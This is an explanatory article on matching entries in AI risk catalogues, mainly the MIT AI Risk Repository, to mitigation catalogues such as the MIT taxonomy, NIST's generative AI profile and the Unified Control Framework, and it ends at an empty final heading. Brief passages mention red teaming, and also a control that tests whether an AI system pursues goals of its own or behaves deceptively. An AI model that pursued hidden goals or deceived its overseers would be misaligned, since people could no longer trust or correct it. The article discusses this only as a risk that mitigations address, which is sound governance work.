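# Linking catalogues of AI risks to catalogues of mitigations

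## What is being linked, and what a link claims

A catalogue of AI risks is a structured list of ways artificial intelligence (AI) may cause harm, such as a recruitment program marking down women or a chatbot helping someone build a weapon. A catalogue of mitigations is a list of actions that may make such harm less likely or less severe, such as testing a model before release or restricting who can use it. Governments, standards bodies, companies and academics have published many catalogues of both kinds, most of them since 2020 and often in conflicting vocabularies. More recently, several groups have begun to match entries in one kind of catalogue with entries in the other. A company worried about fraud could then look up the actions that address it, and a regulator could see which risks a company's safety measures address.

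Much of this work comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that works closely with the University of Queensland. According to its *About Us* page, the programme keeps separate collections of risks, mitigations, incidents and laws because no single dataset captures the whole subject.

### Risk, risk source, harm and mitigation

The MIT researchers take their basic vocabulary from the Society for Risk Analysis, whose members study risk in general. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) lists seven definitions of risk, since earlier attempts to settle on one had failed. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, adopt the shortest, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", and define an AI risk as one where the occurrence arises from the development, deployment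 or use of AI. An earlier MIT definition mentioned only development and deployment. Adding "use" makes clear that a hospital or bank that only buys finished systems also runs AI risks.

Harm is the damage itself. Aven and colleagues define it narrowly, as physical or psychological injury or damage. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), which was meant to provide text that drafters of AI safety standards could copy, defines it more broadly as "a negative event or negative social development entailing value damage or loss", whether to people, property or the environment. Including social developments matters for AI because some of the risks in the catalogues, such as a growing concentration of power in a few companies, may never injure an identifiable person.

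A risk source is something that can give rise to a risk, alone or in combination with other things, so it comes before the harm in the causal chain. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that diagnoses skin cancer with an image-recognition model that is less accurate on darker skin. The harm is a missed or late diagnosis, and one likely risk source is training images that include too few dark-skinned patients. A mitigation can act on the source, by adding images of darker skin, or further along the path to harm, by having a doctor check every negative result.

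Catalogues differ on where they draw the line between a risk and a risk source. Gipiškis and colleagues remark that what they call risk sources correspond to what the MIT researchers call risks. The MIT list includes both risks and risk sources. "Environmental harm" is a kind of damage, while "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers who cut corners on safety, is a condition that may lead to many kinds of damage. A link from a mitigation to competitive dynamics therefore claims only that the action may ease the race, not that anyone will be safer as a result. Gipiškis and colleagues also count inadequate safety measures as risk sources, so a misleading test could itself be one.

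Aven and colleagues define mitigation as a "process of actions to reduce risk". Saeri and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, combine this with actuarial and cybersecurity sources to define it as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". For example, checking customers' identities reduces likelihood by keeping some ill-intentioned people away from a model, while a plan for shutting the model down after an accident reduces impact.

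Taken literally, this definition excludes any action that fails to reduce a risk. Gipiškis and colleagues define a "risk management measure" more broadly, as a measure designed to lower risk, alone or together with others, and they include measures that only identify a risk. The MIT team could not apply the stricter definition to its entries, because it took them from published documents and did not evaluate whether they work. So in practice, a "mitigation" in a catalogue is an action that somebody has proposed as one.

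Gipiškis and colleagues follow the European Union's AI Act and define risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Aven and colleagues treat that combination as one way of describing a risk, and they warn that no such metric is the risk itself. Someone can list a "possibility" without any numbers, but to show that an action has reduced it, they need at least a rough estimate of how likely or how severe the harm was before and after.

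### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The risks in most of the MIT work come from the AI Risk Repository, a public database that the team first released in August 2024. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, searched the literature for documents that classify AI risks, added others that experts recommended, and copied out every risk category they found. The current version holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents, and the same danger can appear many times under different names because the entries come from separate lists. Slattery and colleagues sort the entries under two schemes. The first records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment. The second records the kind of hazard or harm, and researchers use this one to link risks to mitigations.

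The taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The subdomains range from the familiar ("fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation") to the speculative ("AI welfare and rights"). Slattery and colleagues could place 87% of the entries, and the rest lacked detail or did not describe a risk. The average source document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a company that works from a single published list will probably miss most of them. Links recorded by number can be misread, because subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons in the paper but fraud on the live page.

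### Why one list is not enough

Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a design. A checklist helps a team notice a risk but does not cover what to do about it. The Repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact. Its creators acknowledge that the best ways to mitigate even the most important risks remain unclear.

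The right action also depends on the organisation taking it. In the 2026 study, Saeri and colleagues compare the hospital with a retailer that uses the same image-recognition model to process returned goods. The retailer worries that fraudsters will learn to fool the model. Both organisations control how they deploy the model but had no say in how its developer trained it. The hospital can compare the model's accuracy across skin tones before relying on it, but cannot easily retrain it. A risk's name may also be too vague to act on. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to government surveillance, and a fix for the leak would do nothing about the surveillance.

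A list of mitigations has the opposite defect. Many of the actions the MIT team collected did not specify which risk they were meant to address. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a draft that preceded the paper of the same name, explains that an organisation trying to prevent misinformation would probably need a different mitigation from one worried about a model with dangerous capabilities. Without a stated purpose, it is hard to choose between mitigations, and hard to judge one afterwards because nobody has specified what should have improved. Common labels do not supply the purpose either. "Red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave, covers many methods aimed at many different threats, and experts disagree on who should carry it out. A company that reports having "red-teamed" its model may have looked for racist output, for help with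 bomb-making, or for ways to steal the model.

### A small link table

A link is a recorded claim that a particular mitigation addresses a particular risk. A link table collects such claims in a grid, with mitigations as rows and risks as columns. The example below uses three common mitigations and three risks from the Repository, with shortened names. The ticks are common-sense guesses and are only for illustration.

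| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Discrimination | False information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Limits on access | ✓ | | |
| Labelling of AI-made content | | | ✓ |

Almost every cell in the table is open to dispute. Outside testing, in which people independent of the developer examine a model before its public release, has three ticks, but each stands for a different test. A specialist in pathogens might check whether the model helps with weapons, a statistician would compare error rates between groups of people, and a third person would check answers against known facts. A developer who had paid for only one of these tests could still cite all three ticks. Testing also reduces risk only if the developer acts on the result by repairing the model or holding it back, and the table has no place to record that step.

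The blank cell for access limits and discrimination is also open to dispute. If "limits on access" means checking customers' identities, the blank looks right, because a lender with every right to use a model can still turn down applicants unfairly. But the MIT researchers also count bans on high-stakes applications as access management. A developer that forbids customers to use its model for hiring or lending has done something about discrimination, so on that reading the cell should have a tick.

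Labelling, for instance with a hidden watermark, shows that a machine made a picture or a text, but not whether the content is true. A label would not correct a chatbot's mistaken medical advice. The Repository's subdomain for false information covers errors that a system produces inadvertently, while deliberate disinformation campaigns belong to another subdomain. Labelling is more obviously useful against those campaigns, so whoever ticked the cell may have had them in mind and ticked the wrong column.

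### What a tick can mean

Even if everyone agreed on the definitions of the rows and columns, a tick would still be ambiguous. It could mean that the mitigation is relevant to the risk, is intended to reduce it, or has been shown to reduce it. These claims need different evidence, and the cell for access limits and weapons shows how much the claims differ.

Any informed reader can judge from the two descriptions that access limits are relevant to weapons, since both concern what strangers can do with a model. This is a weak claim, and it does not establish whether the mitigation reduces or increases the risk. Aven and colleagues use the term "risk trade-off" for an intervention against one risk that increases another or shifts it to other people. For example, a filter that strips hateful language from training text is relevant to discrimination, but it may also remove passages in which members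 of a minority write about themselves, and the model may then serve them worse.

A claim about intention requires a statement of purpose from whoever designed or recommended the measure. For access limits, such a statement is easy to find. The MIT taxonomy describes access management as a way to prevent deliberate misuse, among other things. A reader can check the claim against the document, but the document shows only what its writers hoped the measure would do, and they may have been wrong.

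Showing that access limits have reduced the risk would require comparing how many people obtained dangerous help with the limits in place and how many would have done so without them, and checking whether the people turned away moved to another model. The result would be an amount, which a tick cannot record. It would also be specific to the system and to how the measure was applied, since, as Saeri and colleagues note in the 2025 paper, a mitigation works only as well as the organisation implements it. Evidence can also be preliminary. Gipiškis and colleagues mark some of their measures as experimental, where published studies often report an effect but the drawbacks are not yet well understood. This kind of claim does not depend on intention, since a measure adopted for one purpose may turn out to reduce another risk.

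Researchers who build a link table from published frameworks can usually record only relevance or intention, because the frameworks mostly consist of recommendations. A manager who sees a tick in every column may conclude that the company has dealt with every risk, even though the ticks show only that somebody thought the measures would help. A blank cell is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the mitigation has no bearing on the risk, that nobody has considered the pair, or that someone tried the measure and it failed.

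### From separate catalogues to links

The work of joining risks to mitigations is recent, and most of the main steps so far have come from the MIT group.

- 2023–2024: Separate catalogues appeared. The British government published a collection of safety processes for the most advanced AI in 2023, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a guide to the risks of generative AI in 2024. The first Repository, in August 2024, held about 770 risk categories from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Two months later Gipiškis and colleagues put risk sources and measures into one catalogue.
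- July 2025: The MIT group released its draft list of mitigations, sorted by type, and called for someone to map them to risks.
- December 2025: The fourth version of the Repository came out, and so did the full paper on mitigations, in which Saeri and colleagues described the mapping as a critical next step.
- April 2026: Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026), in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, presented a web tool that displays risks, incidents and governance documents for the same subdomain side by side and leaves readers to draw the connections. A systematic mapping between risks and mitigations was still an idea that Michaels was exploring.
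- November 2026: The company study by Saeri and colleagues reported that large companies rarely tie the mitigations they publish to a specific risk.

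## Collecting mitigations and sorting them into types

Linking mitigations to risks requires a list of mitigations that can be compared with one another. In 2025 the MIT team made such a list by copying the mitigations out of 13 published documents and sorting them into types. Saeri and colleagues report the same counts in the July draft and the December paper, but the draft describes the team's method in more detail.

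### Choosing the documents

Saeri and colleagues call their method a rapid evidence scan, a shortened kind of literature review. They picked documents they judged to be important (purposive sampling), whereas a systematic review would use a fixed search and fixed rules so that others could repeat it. They began with documents they knew from earlier projects, followed up the references, searched for work by prominent authors and organisations, and watched social media. They then screened the candidates informally. To qualify, a document had to be public, date from 2023 to 2025, and contain a structured list of mitigations.

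This is a quick way to find influential documents, but another team could reasonably have chosen a different 13. All are in English, and most come from institutions or authors in the United States, the European Union or Britain. In *Explore the Frameworks in the AI Risk Mitigation Database*, Lloyd George (2025), the scan's second author, later announced a public set of slides with excerpts from each document, which makes the choice easier to check.

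The documents differ greatly in length and purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to generative AI supplied the most mitigations, 203. The British government's collection of safety processes for the most advanced AI supplied 170. A report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, comparing the safety practices of six AI companies supplied 87. Gipiškis and colleagues supplied 83, and a risk-management guide from the University of California, Berkeley supplied 80. The other eight documents supplied only 208 in total. They include two surveys of experts, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state's governor vetoed.

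An entry in the list may therefore be a proposed legal duty, a voluntary suggestion, a criterion for rating companies, or a practice that a survey asked experts about. The taxonomy sorts them all the same way, so a reader who wants to know how strongly an action was recommended has to check the source.

### Copying out 831 entries

The team recorded an identifier, a name and a description for each mitigation, keeping the document's own wording where it could. If a mitigation had no name, a team member wrote one. If it had no description, the team member used an excerpt or left the field out. Saeri and colleagues do not list a field for the risk that each mitigation addresses. Some of the 13 documents name risks beside their mitigations, but the paper records this only for each document as a whole.

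Saeri and colleagues describe the 831 mitigations as "distinct", but the totals for the separate documents add up to exactly 831. This suggests that the team counted an action once for every document that recommends it. If five documents call for outside audits, outside audits probably appear five times. The figure is best read as a count of recommendations, and there are probably far fewer different actions an organisation could take.

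The team had planned to rely heavily on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For extraction, team members attached a document and asked a model to list the mitigations in it, using OpenAI's o3 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 4. Partway through, they found that the models had missed some mitigations, merged others, and sometimes listed ones that were not in the document. They then went back through the documents by hand to confirm that the database was complete and contained no spurious entries.

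If a model overlooks the only mitigation for a risk, a link table will show that risk as having none. If it invents a mitigation for a risk that has none, the table will hide a real gap. Merging several mitigations into one makes it harder to say which of them addresses which risk.

The models were more useful for classification. Team members gave a model the draft taxonomy along with a mitigation's name and description, and asked for the best-fitting type, a confidence score and a justification. The model could also suggest secondary types or answer that no type fitted. A team member then read every entry and either accepted the model's proposal or changed it and recorded why. Several other members checked the results for consistency.

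Saeri and colleagues attribute the better result to having a person review every classification. They report neither how often reviewers overruled a model nor how often two reviewers agreed, so it is hard to judge how good the models' proposals were. Reviewers may also accept a model's plausible suggestion when another type would fit equally well, and the taxonomy has many such borderline cases. The models date from the first half of 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones, so the trial is a poor guide to how a current model would do.

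### Five ways of grouping

To build the taxonomy, the team first extracted the mitigations from four documents and looked for clusters among them, giving considerable weight to the headings that the documents already used. It tried five ways of grouping:

- by stage of risk management, such as identifying, assessing or reducing a risk;
- by stage in the life of an AI system, from design and training to deployment and use (the "lifecycle");
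- by actor, meaning whoever designs, carries out, enforces or is affected by the mitigation;
- by the risk that the mitigation addresses;
- by whether the mitigation acts on the AI system itself or on the behaviour of people and organisations (the "socio-technical" distinction).

Two examples show how the groupings differ. Suppose a company checks customers' identities before letting them use a model. The check reduces a risk, takes place at deployment, is the responsibility of the company that sells access, and acts on people. In a grouping by risk, it could go under weapons, cyberattacks or fraud. A company's promise not to punish employees who report safety problems doesn't belong to any particular stage of a system's life and could help with almost any risk, but it clearly acts on an organisation.

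Saeri and colleagues combined the lifecycle and socio-technical groupings because that combination fit the largest share of mitigations. They do not separately explain why grouping by risk did worse, but a likely reason is that many entries do not specify a risk, so the team would have had to guess. Others, like the promise to employees, would have belonged under nearly every heading.

The choice also fits the aims that Saeri and colleagues set out in the July draft. They wanted to group actions carried out by similar people, at a similar stage or in a similar way, to write descriptions that engineers, policymakers and executives could all understand, and to include as many mitigations as possible. They acknowledge that this breadth made the taxonomy less coherent, and they think the other groupings could also be worth developing. The drawback for somebody who wants to know what to do about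 a particular risk is that the types describe how an organisation works and leave out the harm it is trying to prevent.

The team then revised this first version in three rounds. In each round, it classified everything it had extracted so far, looked at what did not fit, collected comments from its members, changed the types, and tried the new version on another document. If each round added one new document, seven of the 13 documents helped shape the taxonomy, and the team sorted the other six into the finished version.

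The team classified 815 of the 831 entries (98%). This share is high partly because the team had changed the types to fit leftover entries, and because some types are very broad. A harder test would be to ask people outside the team to sort the same entries independently and check whether their results agree.

### The 4 categories and 23 subcategories

The finished taxonomy has four categories. *Governance and oversight* covers the structures and policies that people in an organisation use to keep control of AI, such as a committee with the power to veto a release. *Technical and security* covers safeguards that protect a system or constrain its behaviour. *Operational process* covers how organisations test, deploy and monitor systems and respond when something goes wrong. *Transparency and accountability* covers what organisations disclose and how outsiders can check it.

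The table below gives the number of entries in each subcategory, its share of all 831 entries (recomputed from the counts), and the number of documents in which it appears. The examples come from the paper and its online companion, *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, and some are reworded.

| Category and subcategory | Entries | Share | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process (total) | 295 | 35.5% | 13 | |
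| Testing and auditing | 127 | 15.3% | 12 | Red teaming |
| Data governance | 57 | 6.9% | 7 | Filtering harmful content out of data |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 6.0% | 9 | Automated detection of misuse |
| Incident response and recovery | 30 | 3.6% | 9 | Emergency shutdown procedure |
| Access management | 23 | 2.8% | 7 | Checks on customers' identities |
| Staged deployment | 8 | 1.0% | 5 | Gradual expansion of the user base |
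| Governance and oversight (total) | 248 | 29.8% | 13 | |
| Risk management | 125 | 15.0% | 13 | Risk assessment before deployment |
| Board structure and oversight | 35 | 4.2% | 8 | Power to veto a deployment |
| Safety decision frameworks | 31 | 3.7% | 11 | Conditions that trigger a pause in deployment |
| Societal impact assessment | 28 | 3.4% | 7 | Assessment of effects on fundamental rights |
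| Environmental impact management | 11 | 1.3% | 5 | Carbon footprint assessment |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 1.2% | 7 | Anonymous reporting channel |
| Conflict of interest protections | 8 | 1.0% | 3 | Plan for redistributing windfall profits |
| Transparency and accountability (total) | 171 | 20.6% | 13 | |
| Risk disclosure | 44 | 5.3% | 11 | Notice to government before deployment |
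| System documentation | 37 | 4.5% | 10 | Model card (a fact sheet about a model) |
| Incident reporting | 30 | 3.6% | 11 | Mandatory notice of security breaches |
| Governance disclosure | 24 | 2.9% | 9 | Published safety strategy |
| Third-party system access | 19 | 2.3% | 7 | Access programme for outside researchers |
| User rights and recourse | 19 | 2.3% | 5 | Appeal process |
| Technical and security (total) | 101 | 12.2% | 12 | |
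| Model safety engineering | 38 | 4.6% | 7 | Filters on a model's inputs and outputs |
| Model and infrastructure security | 32 | 3.9% | 11 | Tracking of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| Content safety controls | 22 | 2.6% | 6 | Watermarks in AI-made media |
| Model alignment | 9 | 1.1% | 5 | Training on people's ratings of a model's answers |
| Unclassified | 16 | 1.9% | 8 | "Safety-first culture" |

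The six transparency subcategories add up to 173 entries, but Saeri and colleagues give a category total of 171. They do not explain the difference, which is too small to affect any comparison here.

### What the counts measure

Nearly two thirds of the entries fall under operational process or governance, and only about an eighth are technical. The categories for testing and auditing and for risk management together make up 30%. These counts depend heavily on which documents the team chose and on how finely each document divides its advice, so they are weak evidence that AI safety consists mostly of procedures and committees rather than engineering.

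The NIST guide and the British collection supply 373 of the 831 entries, or 45%. The NIST guide has about twenty times as many as Senate Bill 1047, although the bill would have had the force of law. The median document has 42 entries. An instruction adds ten entries if it is split into ten steps, but only one if the same steps are written in a single sentence. One entry in the Berkeley guide recommends auditing, red teaming and staged release together. It counts once, but the team could not classify it, so it adds nothing to the totals for any of the three.

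Counting the documents in each row, rather than the entries, changes the ranking. Data governance has 57 entries and whistleblower protection has 10, but each appears in 7 of the 13 documents. Incident reporting has fewer entries than post-deployment monitoring (30 compared with 50) but appears in more documents (11). Counting documents removes the effect of long lists, but the result still depends on which documents were chosen.

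Saeri and colleagues single out five subcategories as rare, writing that each makes up less than 1% of the entries. Only conflict of interest protections and staged deployment are below 1%, with 8 entries each (0.96%). Model alignment (9 entries), whistleblower protection (10) and environmental impact management (11) are slightly above it. Together, the five make up 5.5%.

In the July draft, the team highlighted model alignment, which covers methods for making AI systems understand and follow human values and intentions. It found the low count of nine entries striking because it regards alignment as fundamental to preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. A simpler explanation is that the team collected frameworks, while researchers mostly publish alignment methods in technical papers. Saeri and colleagues cite a comprehensive survey of alignment research, but it is not among the 13 documents.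 The count therefore shows that these frameworks seldom cover alignment methods, and does not measure how much work researchers have done on them.

Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a type appears need not reflect its importance or how widely organisations have adopted it. They add in the draft that where they drew the boundaries affects the counts.

### Entries that did not fit

The 16 unclassified entries come from eight documents. Several describe good practice for any software, such as building infrastructure that can grow with demand. Others concern communication. One, from an expert survey, is "avoiding hype", which means not releasing models in ways likely to create excitement, for instance by overstating results. Another is testifying to policymakers about catastrophic risks.

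Another group describes the character of an organisation. "Company risk culture" covers top managers expressing values and giving employees guidance on safety, and "safety-first culture" covers policies that encourage critical thinking. Saeri and colleagues explain that such conditions are hard to turn into separate actions. They see a tension with their approach, because a catalogue of actions favours what an observer can see an organisation doing. A company could adopt every action on the list and still have employees who are afraid to speak up. They recommend that researchers study such conditions, including competitive pressure and how teams work, because these may explain why some organisations apply mitigations well and others do not.

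A few of the 16 are harder to explain. Gipiškis and colleagues propose training a model so that modifying it for malicious purposes would be too expensive. This concrete technical safeguard seems to fit the team's own definition of model safety engineering, which includes protection against exploitation. Another entry is a proposal for governments to set up institutes that study AI risks. This is an action, but one for governments, while most of the taxonomy describes what companies can do.

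The team could not place 1 of the 373 entries from the NIST guide and the British collection, compared with 4 of the 42 entries from the Unified Control Framework, a set of controls for companies in general. The taxonomy therefore seems to fit guidance for AI developers better than guidance for ordinary companies that use AI, though the numbers are small.

### Where the types overlap

Risk management is the only subcategory that appears in all 13 documents, and it is the least clearly defined. The first International AI Safety Report describes it as identifying, evaluating, mitigating and monitoring risks. Other documents add governance, meaning the rules and responsibilities for carrying out this process. Under these definitions, mitigation is one part of risk management, whereas the MIT taxonomy lists risk management as one kind of mitigation.

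As a result, the team found that many actions could go under this heading. It used the heading for a review of whether a laboratory's safety framework is adequate, a formal method for analysing how accidents arise in complex systems, and updated checks for buying generative AI. Experts also disagree about the term or do not know it. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2023 survey, one of the 13 documents, which asked experts about 50 safety practices. "Enterprise risk management" drew the highest share of "I don't know" answers, at 26%. The July draft warns that an organisation could do almost anything about AI risks and believe, or claim, that it was practising risk management. In a link table, a row with this label would have a tick in every column, because dealing with any risk counts as managing it.

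The testing and auditing category is similarly hard to work with because it covers red teaming, internal and external audits, standard performance tests, and rewards for people who report flaws. These differ in who does the work and in how the results could lower a risk. For example, an outside auditor may check whether a company followed its own rules, while a red team tries to make the model break them.

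The team also acknowledges overlaps between subcategories. It lists safety decision frameworks, risk disclosure, post-deployment monitoring and societal impact assessment as close to risk management. It lists risk management, model safety engineering and third-party system access as close to testing and auditing. These eight subcategories hold 462 entries, or 56% of the total, and a careful reader might have chosen a different type for any of them.

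Some mitigations fit more than one of the four categories. If an outside laboratory tests whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, the test could fit under testing and auditing, an operational subcategory whose examples include evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It could also fit under third-party system access, a transparency subcategory whose examples include capability assessments by third parties. Background checks on staff appear under both conflict of interest protections, which is a governance subcategory, and model and infrastructure security, which is a technical one. Someone looking for every mitigation of a given kind would have to search several parts of the catalogue.

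In the July draft, the team suggested ways to split the two large subcategories. Risk assessment could become a separate type from the actions that follow it. Testing could be divided by when it takes place, who does it or what it examines. The December paper keeps the original 23 subcategories.

### Limits of the catalogue and its use by others

Saeri and colleagues state the main limits of their work. They did not search the literature systematically or consult widely with experts, and they left out mitigations specific to one sector or use. They grouped entries according to the language of the documents, so they may have carried over the documents' confusions, including those about risk management. They did not assess the mitigations' effectiveness, cost, or effects on one another. Most of the documents address developers and deployers of the most capable general-purpose systems, and are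 less useful to regulators, buyers, users, or people on whom AI is used.

Other researchers have adopted the taxonomy, and some have added to it. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of research on young people and AI, sorts countermeasures into the 23 subcategories and records whether each one has only been proposed, has reached design or implementation, or has been evaluated. This label, which the MIT scan lacks, separates ideas from tested measures. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) extends the taxonomy with categories drawn from responses to real incidents.

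Credo AI, a company that sells software for managing AI risks, also drew on the MIT taxonomy to organise the mappings in its own framework of more than 100 controls, according to a testimonial by its head of AI, Ian Eisenberg, published by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Eisenberg is also the first author of the Unified Control Framework, one of the 13 documents from which the MIT team built the taxonomy. Later catalogues may therefore agree with the MIT one partly because they draw on the same sources, so their agreement is weak evidence that the types are right.

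### The planned systematic review

When the team released the draft in July 2025, it announced plans for a systematic review of academic papers, reports from outside academic publishing, and advice from experts. According to Lloyd George, the review was under way by the end of August.

The December paper argues that such a review could address the scan's main limits, with a wider panel of experts helping to find and classify documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page for the mitigation work, *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, describes the same 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks and calls the taxonomy a draft.

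A revised version of the database could use several schemes, with separate labels for actor, lifecycle stage and risk addressed. A check on customers' identities could then be classed as a task for the company selling access, a deployment measure and a response to fraud.

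## How frameworks record which risks a mitigation addresses

Many of the documents behind the MIT database connect their recommendations to risks. Some label each recommendation with risks, some use numbered cross-references, and some put a risk and its mitigation under the same heading. Anyone building a link table from these documents needs to know which method each one uses, because the methods support different conclusions.

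### Explicit, implicit and absent links

Saeri and colleagues sorted their 13 documents by how each document connects mitigations to risks. They coded a document as explicit if it matched its mitigations to categories of risk, and as implicit if it only mentioned risks in the wording of the mitigations.

| Links to risks | Documents | Mitigations | Share of the 831 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 7 | 539 | 64.9% |
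| Implicit | 2 | 221 | 26.6% |
| None | 4 | 71 | 8.5% |

Seven documents link mitigations to risks explicitly: the NIST guide to generative AI, the Future of Life Institute's comparison of companies, the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues, the Berkeley guide, the Unified Control Framework, the draft EU code of practice, and one of the two expert surveys. The other survey and the British government's collection do so implicitly. The first International AI Safety Report, California's Senate Bill 1047, a risk-management framework for the most advanced AI, and a paper on the use of evidence in AI policy contain no such links.

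The British collection includes a mitigation called "Model Evaluation of Dangerous Capabilities", which is linked to risks only implicitly. The name mentions a danger, but the reader has to decide which risks the mitigation covers. The MIT Repository's subdomain for AI systems with dangerous capabilities seems a safe match. That subdomain covers help with weapons and cyberattacks, which the Repository also lists under malicious use, so two careful readers could easily disagree about whether to link the mitigation to malicious use as well.

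The labels describe whole documents, so they do not show that every mitigation in a document has a link. One entry from the implicit group, "avoiding hype", has no stated risk. Many of the 831 mitigations have no stated risk, which would be surprising if nearly two thirds of them had explicit links, so 539 is better read as a rough upper limit on the number that do. More than a third of the 539 come from the NIST guide.

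### Controls tied to risks and laws

The most systematic way to record links is to number the mitigations and list the risks each one addresses. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) does this for companies that have to both manage AI risks and obey AI laws. It has 42 controls, 50 "risk scenarios" and a set of legal requirements. Each control comes with a description, guidance on carrying it out, and links to the scenarios and requirements it addresses.

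Under CONTROL-037, "Implement AI alignment validation system", a company tests whether an AI system keeps the goals its developers intended, monitors those goals for drift, and looks for deceptive behaviour. Saeri and colleagues report that the control is explicitly linked to the scenario "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Eisenberg and colleagues took that scenario from the MIT Repository, so anyone building a link table with the MIT subdomains as columns could copy the link almost unchanged.

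One control can meet a legal requirement and address several risks. Under CONTROL-009, a company documents a system's training data and design. Eisenberg and colleagues use this control to meet the technical documentation requirement in the EU AI Act, and they link it to the risks that nobody can understand how a system works and that users rely on it too much. The company can write the documentation once and count it towards all three.

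A link to a risk, unlike a link to a law, means that the control generally mitigates the scenario, whatever system the company has. Eisenberg and colleagues assume that the effect is more than negligible but do not estimate its size. They present these links as initial guidance that a company should refine for its own case.

Eisenberg and colleagues intend the controls they link to a law to be enough for compliance. For each requirement, they look for the smallest set of controls that would satisfy it, along with the particular tasks the law demands. They link New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software used in hiring, to a control on fairness testing. The law also requires a calculation of disparate impact, meaning how far outcomes differ between groups of people, so this calculation becomes one of the tasks under that control. The links to risks have no comparable standard, because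 nobody has defined how much testing would be enough to deal with discrimination. No independent body has yet checked whether the legal links produce compliance.

Eisenberg and colleagues tested the framework by matching it to Colorado's AI Act, a state law passed in 2024. They matched 13 of the 14 requirements. The other was a duty to disclose any discrimination that a company discovers in its system, and they added a control for reporting and responding to incidents to cover it. CONTROL-037 does not appear in the Colorado table, where the requirements concern matters such as impact assessments, notices to consumers and appeals against decisions. A company that chose its controls only from this law would therefore have no reason to test whether its system pursues goals of its own.

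Eisenberg and colleagues built the framework by writing at least one control for each of its 50 risk scenarios, then merging overlapping controls, which reduced the total from more than 100 to about 40. Every scenario therefore has a control, so the framework cannot reveal a coverage gap among its own scenarios. To check the links, they asked practitioners to review them, interviewed colleagues, and used Anthropic's Claude model to look for gaps and inconsistencies. These checks show that informed people found the links plausible.

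Before the last control was added, the library had 41 controls, each linked to between one and eight scenarios, with an average of 4.1. That gives about 170 links, which would fill only about 8% of a grid of 2,050 cells. Some columns of the grid would be identical. Eisenberg and colleagues linked their scenarios for toxic, sexually abusive and violent content to the same controls, because the differences lie in how a company carries out the controls. They have published only some of the links, in an interactive chart, so readers cannot rebuild the whole grid from the paper.

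### Risk tags on suggested actions

A simpler method is to tag each recommendation with the risks it addresses. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) first lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including false information, harmful bias, and easier access to weapons. It then gives tables of suggested actions, sorted by what an organisation does to manage risk (govern, map, measure and manage). A column beside each action lists its risk tags.

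Action GV-1.3-003, for example, asks developers to make a test plan before they build a highly capable model. The plan should include periodic checks on whether the model could misuse weapons knowledge or offensive cyber capabilities. It is tagged "CBRN Information or Capabilities" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and "Information Security". Both tags closely match the action's wording, so the links are easy to accept.

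NIST explains that the tags link actions with "relevant" risks, which is a weaker claim than Eisenberg and colleagues make and easier to apply to administrative advice. Action GV-1.6-001 is to list an organisation's generative AI systems in an inventory, and it has the tag "Information Security". An inventory does not stop attacks by itself, but a security team will struggle to protect systems it does not know exist.

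The first 36 actions, which deal with policies and responsibilities, have 81 tags between them. Twelve of the actions have only one tag, and one action has six. The weapons tag appears on 13 of them and the environmental tag on none. This may simply reflect the subject of these actions, but the tags also contain some inconsistencies that would cause trouble in a link table:

- GV-1.3-001 advises organisations to consider emotional attachment to AI, new security vulnerabilities and untruthful output when they rank risks. It lacks the tags for human-AI interaction, information security and false information, although it mentions all of these in its wording.
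- GV-1.3-007 calls for a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk, and GV-1.7-001 calls for the ability to deactivate a system when necessary. The two actions are closely related, but the only tag they share is information security.
- GV-1.4-002, on acceptable use policies, has the tag "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the 12 risks.

A researcher could copy the tags unchanged, or correct them and add links that the wording implies. The corrected table would probably be more useful, but some of its links would be the researcher's own judgements rather than NIST's.

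NIST also limited tags to risks for which it saw existing empirical evidence, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The 12 risks therefore include no equivalent of the scenario behind CONTROL-037, in which a system pursues its own goals, so a NIST action that helped with that risk could not be tagged for it. The actions mostly concern governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before release, and disclosing incidents, because the working group that advised NIST concentrated on those topics. A risk with few tagged actions may just fall outside them.

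### Dangers and remedies side by side

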